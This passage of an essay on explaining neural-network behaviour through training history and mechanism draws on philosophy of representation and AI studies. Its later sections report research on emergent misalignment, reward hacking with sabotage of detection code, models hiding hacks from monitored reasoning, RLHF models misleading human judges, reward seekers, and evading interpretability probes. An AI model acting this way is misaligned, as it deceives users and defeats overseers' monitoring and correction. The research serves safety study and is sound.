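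Philosophers have faced the same problem with frogs. A frog snaps at anything small, dark and moving, which usually gets it fed in its natural habitat. Fodor asked whether the state that makes it snap represents flies or small, dark, moving things, since detecting either would have been equally useful. For Millikan, the answer depends on what the state must match for the systems that *use* it to do their job. The frog's digestion needs food, and the part of the model that chooses the closing bracket needs information about nesting, so on this view a low average misrepresents a nested list. For Neander, the answer depends on what the system that *produces* the state can respond to. A frog's eyes can't detect nutrients, and the averaging head can't detect nesting as such, so on her view the average is correct and the mistake comes later, when the model relies on it.

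More measurements of the circuit would not resolve this disagreement. Training gives researchers a reason to call the bracket wrong, but they also need a theory of representation to say which internal state was in error.

Functions can also change. A penguin's flippers descend from wings that natural selection favoured for flight, but they are no longer for flying, so some philosophers define a trait's function by recent selection alone. Post-training can similarly give a feature a new use. A feature that helped predict what liars in novels say during pre-training might later affect what the model tells users.

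### Explaining a network by its task

In "What Does It Mean to Understand a Neural Network?" (2019), the neuroscientists Timothy Lillicrap and Konrad Kording argued for starting with training. A programmer can define a network that learns to recognise objects in fewer than 100 lines of code, but the trained network has millions of weights. They concluded that such a network is far easier to understand through the code that produced it than through its trained weights. They suspected the same is true of brains.

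An explanation of why a network gives correct answers has to mention the training data as well as the training code, because the same code run on sums with wrong answers would produce a network that adds wrongly. A language model's training data is far longer than its code and possibly harder to summarise than its weights, but a short description of the data can still be informative.

In "Embers of Autoregression" (2023), Thomas McCoy and colleagues tried to predict a language model's mistakes from a description of its training. They reasoned that because language models learn mainly by predicting internet text, the models should do better when the task, the input and the right answer are all common in that text, even for tasks where frequency ought not to matter.

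One test used a cipher that moves every letter a fixed number of places through the alphabet. With a shift of 13, "hello" becomes "uryyb". Decoding is mechanical, so an unlikely sentence should be no harder than a likely one. GPT-4 correctly decoded 51 per cent of messages that were likely sequences of words, but only 13 per cent of unlikely ones. It did better with a shift of 13, which people often use online to hide spoilers, than with rarer shifts. It was also better at multiplying by 9/5 and adding 32, which converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, than at a calculation of the same form that has no common use.

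In 2024, McCoy and colleagues repeated the tests on OpenAI's o1-preview, an early model trained to reason at length before answering. It did much better, but its accuracy on the cipher still ranged from 47 per cent for the least likely messages to 92 per cent for the most likely. A later stage of training can therefore greatly reduce an effect of an earlier one without removing it, though these figures are too old to be a good guide to how well current models decode ciphers.

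This explains a pattern of errors, and McCoy and colleagues reached it without looking inside the models. It explains much less about how GPT-4 decodes a message when it succeeds. Beckmann and Queloz argue more generally that we can infer little from a training objective about how a model achieves it. A model might decode letter by letter and then drift towards a likely word, or it might guess the whole sentence from a few letters. Both methods would do better on likely sentences.

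### Changing the training

The cipher tests compared the same finished models' answers to different questions. Researchers can get better evidence about the effects of training by changing the training and comparing the resulting models.

In "Emergent Misalignment" (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o further on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for code and the assistant supplies it with a security flaw that it doesn't mention. They then asked the model open questions unrelated to programming. About 20 per cent of its answers were misaligned. For example, it said that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave no misaligned answers.

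They also trained a model on the same flawed code, but with requests in which users asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a computer security class. This model showed almost none of the wider misalignment. "We trained it to write insecure code" is true of both models, so it can't explain why only one of them became misaligned. Thomas Nagel's point about descriptions also applies to causes in training. The description that explains the difference seems closer to "we trained it to harm users without telling them".

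Researchers at OpenAI then looked for the mechanism in GPT-4o. In "Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment" (2025), they compared the model's activations before and after this kind of training and found several features that had become more active. The most important, which they called the "toxic persona" feature, responded most strongly in pre-training text to quotations from morally dubious characters. Increasing this feature's activation made the original model give misaligned answers, and reducing it made the retrained model behave better.

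Pre-training gave the model a way to represent such characters, because predicting text requires predicting what they say. Training on the flawed code made that representation more active, and the model then used it in conversations that had nothing to do with code. This explanation needs both studies, because the experiments on training show why the representation became more active, and the interventions show that the link between the code and the other answers is more than a correlation.

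Anthropic got a similar result with *reward hacking*, getting a high score without doing the task properly, for example by making a program exit before it can fail its tests. In November 2025, Anthropic reported on a model that was given documents about such tricks and then trained on programming tasks where they worked. As the model learned to cheat, it also began to misbehave in other ways. When asked to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the code in 12 per cent of cases.

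The researchers then reworded the training prompts to tell the model that reward hacking was acceptable. The model still cheated on nearly every task where it could, but misaligned behaviour elsewhere fell by 75 to 90 per cent. The rewards were the same and the cheating was about as common, so neither explains the difference. What a model learns from a reward seems to depend on what the rewarded behaviour means in its context.

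Narrow training can also have broad good effects. Samyani and Jozdien report that OpenAI rewarded models for traits such as truthfulness in realistic scenarios, and found that the models improved on several other tests of alignment. When Samyani and Jozdien tried to reproduce this with open models, they succeeded with GPT-OSS-20B but got much weaker results with others. They suggest that their training data was not good enough to improve the newer models, which also had less room for improvement. If so, predicting the effect of a reward requires knowing something about the model being trained as well as the reward.

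### A penalty on what a model admits

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) explains that this text has been very useful to safety researchers, who can check it for signs of trouble. In October 2026, Google described what happened when a training penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning.

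Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), analyses a small training run that was not part of any production model. Over the run, terms related to hacking became 61 per cent less frequent in the model's reasoning. But signs of hacking in its solutions increased by 26 per cent, and the share of hacks that the reasoning did not mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

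If the 26 per cent is a fair guide to the number of hacks, there were 126 by the end for every 100 at the start. Hacks the model didn't mention would have risen from about 11 to 46, while those it did mention would have fallen only from about 89 to 80. The penalty therefore did much more to remove talk of hacking than to prevent hacking. Talk of hacking stayed roughly constant in a comparable run without pressure on the reasoning, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the change. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives the case as an example of why Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

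Leaving out the incriminating words avoided the penalty just as well as not cheating, so someone who knew how the penalty worked could have predicted that the model would stop mentioning its cheating. Someone who knew only the developers' aim would have expected it to cheat less. To explain behaviour by training, we have to identify what the training process responded to, which is sometimes different from what the developers wanted.

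### Rewarding what looks true

In arithmetic, a program can calculate 36 + 59 and reward a model only for answering 95, so the reward depends on whether the answer is right. For most other questions, the reward depends on how a person or another model rates the answer. In "Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF" (2024), Jiaxin Wen and colleagues trained models on human approval and then gave people a few minutes to judge the answers. The training made the models more convincing but no more accurate. The rate at which people accepted wrong answers rose by 24 per cent for questions about a long text and 18 per cent for programming problems.

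Honesty is hard to reward because a judge can see what a model writes but not what it believes. If judges approve of admitted mistakes, training favours admissions that look sincere, whether or not they are.

A frog snaps at small, dark, moving things as a means of catching food, because snapping at them helped its ancestors only when they were edible. In training, by contrast, an approved answer is reinforced whether or not it is true. Selection therefore gives us a reason to say that the model's states have the function of winning approval, but not yet that they have the function of tracking the truth.

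Developers' intention to train an honest model doesn't make the model honest, just as a designer's good intentions don't repair a badly wired calculator. But the intention can still be part of the explanation, because it sets a standard by which a convincing falsehood counts as a failure. One could argue that developers do have this intention, since they choose their judges because they think approval is a good guide to truth, and they throw out models that turn out to be dishonest.

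Another reply is that a model may learn more than the reward requires. If judges check reports in many ways, the easiest way for the model to satisfy them all might be to report every mistake it registers. This could well happen, but finding out whether it has happened in a particular model requires examining the model as well as the reward.

Apollo Research, which studies deceptive AI, worked with OpenAI on a way to detect *reward seekers*, models that have learned to pursue whatever produces their reward rather than the task. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) describes the method. Researchers take copies of a model from different stages of reinforcement learning and train each on invented documents about the preferences of its grader and of another authority, such as users or the law. They then test whose preferences each copy follows. When vigji repeated the experiment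 on Olmo 3, an open model, the effect did not appear. So rewarding verifiably correct answers does not always produce a reward seeker, even though the reward always comes from a grader.

### One recipe, many networks

Training can also produce different mechanisms without any change to the reward. In "BERTs of a Feather Do Not Generalize Together" (2019), McCoy and two colleagues trained the language model BERT 100 times to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The runs differed only in random details, such as the order of the examples. On ordinary test questions, all 100 models scored between 83.6 and 84.8 per cent. On questions that tested whether the models could recognise, for example, that "the doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "the lawyer visited the doctor", scores ranged from 0 to 66.2 per cent.

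The training task explains why all 100 models did about equally well on the ordinary questions. It can't explain why one model failed every question about swapped nouns while another got most of them right, because both had the same task.

Stein and Raidl (2026), in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, argue that such sensitivity is part of how networks learn. They give three reasons why training is hard to understand: a small difference in the starting weights can grow into a large one, each change to the weights affects later changes, and the outcome depends on the training data. Removing these properties would fundamentally change how networks learn, so Stein and Raidl think some of the difficulty may be permanent.

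Simon and colleagues are more hopeful. They point out that nothing about the training process is hidden, because researchers can record every weight at every step and rerun the process. The obstacle is complexity. They expect a theory of training to resemble physics, and interpretability research to resemble biology. They want the theory to predict averages and other broad statistics rather than every detail.

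These views are compatible, because a theory could predict how often a kind of training produces a trait without predicting which runs will produce it. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) takes a step toward such a theory by introducing a formal framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common during reinforcement learning. A theory of this kind could explain why most models from one developer report their mistakes. To explain why a particular model doesn't, researchers would probably have to examine that model.

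### A network assembled by chance

A different objection comes from a thought experiment by Donald Davidson. Lightning strikes a swamp and, by coincidence, produces an exact physical copy of a man. The copy, called Swampman, walks, talks and answers questions just as the man would, but has no past. If mental states depend on a history of selection, Swampman has no mental states.

A faulty disk might fill a file with random numbers that happened to match the weights of a trained model. The two models would give the same answer to every prompt, and every intervention would have the same effect on both. One objection is that training can't be part of why the trained model answers correctly, since the untrained one answers equally well.

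For arithmetic, the trained network is like the lookup table copied from a book, and its untrained twin is like the one filled at random. Training is not part of how either network's answer depends on the question. But without training, nothing explains why the twin has weights that perform addition, so its success is partly a coincidence.

A network that can add is also very unlikely to arise by chance. *AlgZoo*'s smallest network has only ten weights, but if each takes up 32 bits, a random file of the right length would match them about once in 10^96 tries. Anyone who finds a network that can add may therefore safely assume that something selected its weights, even if they know nothing about how.

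The objection is more serious for honesty. Lalor (1998), in *Swampman, Etiology, and Content*, sets out the argument for denying that Swampman has thoughts. Suppose a man has a heart attack just as his double appears. Both clutch their chests, but only the man's heart is malfunctioning, because nothing ever selected the double's heart to pump blood. Likewise, nothing in the double's brain can represent the world incorrectly, and representation requires the possibility of error. By this reasoning, the chance network has no beliefs, so it can be neither honest nor dishonest, even though it writes exactly what its trained twin writes.

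Many people find it hard to accept that belief depends on history. Ludwig asks us to imagine discovering that a person, perhaps oneself, has existed for only five minutes. We would still explain that person's actions by citing their reasons. If that's right, present structure is enough for belief, and an explanation of a model's honesty could leave out its training.

Lalor agrees that something has to explain why a state continues to match the world, but he denies that it must be evolution or a long period of learning. A double who waves away a fly keeps waving only as long as there is a fly to see, and Lalor thinks this contact is enough for the double's states to be about the fly. The chance network could acquire functions in a similar way. If engineers found the file, tested it and kept it because it added correctly, its mechanism would from then on have a history of being kept for adding.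 This seems sensible, and it suggests that testing and release decisions are part of an ordinary model's history, along with its training.

### What history and mechanism each leave out

A network's training history can help explain its behaviour even when researchers know its mechanism well, as with the network that adds modulo 113. Memorising the answers would have fitted its training questions perfectly, so the need for right answers can't explain why it learned a general method. Nanda and colleagues found that the network did memorise the answers at first, during roughly the first 1,400 passes through the data. It then gradually built the trigonometric method alongside them, and finally lost the memorised answers. The training procedure also penalised large weights, and the general method gets the right answers with smaller weights than memorising requires. Without that penalty, the network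 did not switch to the general method under the same conditions.

An account of how a network was trained can reveal things about its behaviour that no study of the finished weights could. It also supports predictions that the mechanism alone doesn't, such as what a network would learn from fewer examples or with a weaker penalty. A developer who wants the next model to be honest needs this knowledge, because that model's weights don't exist yet.

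A mechanism can explain what happened on one occasion. Knowing that a model's training rewarded shortcuts is a reason to suspect its answers in general, but it doesn't identify which answers came from a shortcut. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) reports a clear internal signal that accompanies reward hacking, and probes that detect it while the model is working. Such a probe might catch hacks that a model leaves out of its written reasoning. Showing that the signal helps to cause the hacking would require further tests.

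A model's training history also explains its behaviour in new situations only as far as they resemble the training. If a model was always rewarded for reporting mistakes, and judges were always watching, its history is equally good evidence that it reports every mistake and that it reports them only when it detects a judge. Researchers who told the two apart by looking inside the model might then train it until their probe no longer found a state that detects judges. Google's penalty is a reason for caution, because the model could learn to hide that state from the probe rather than lose it.
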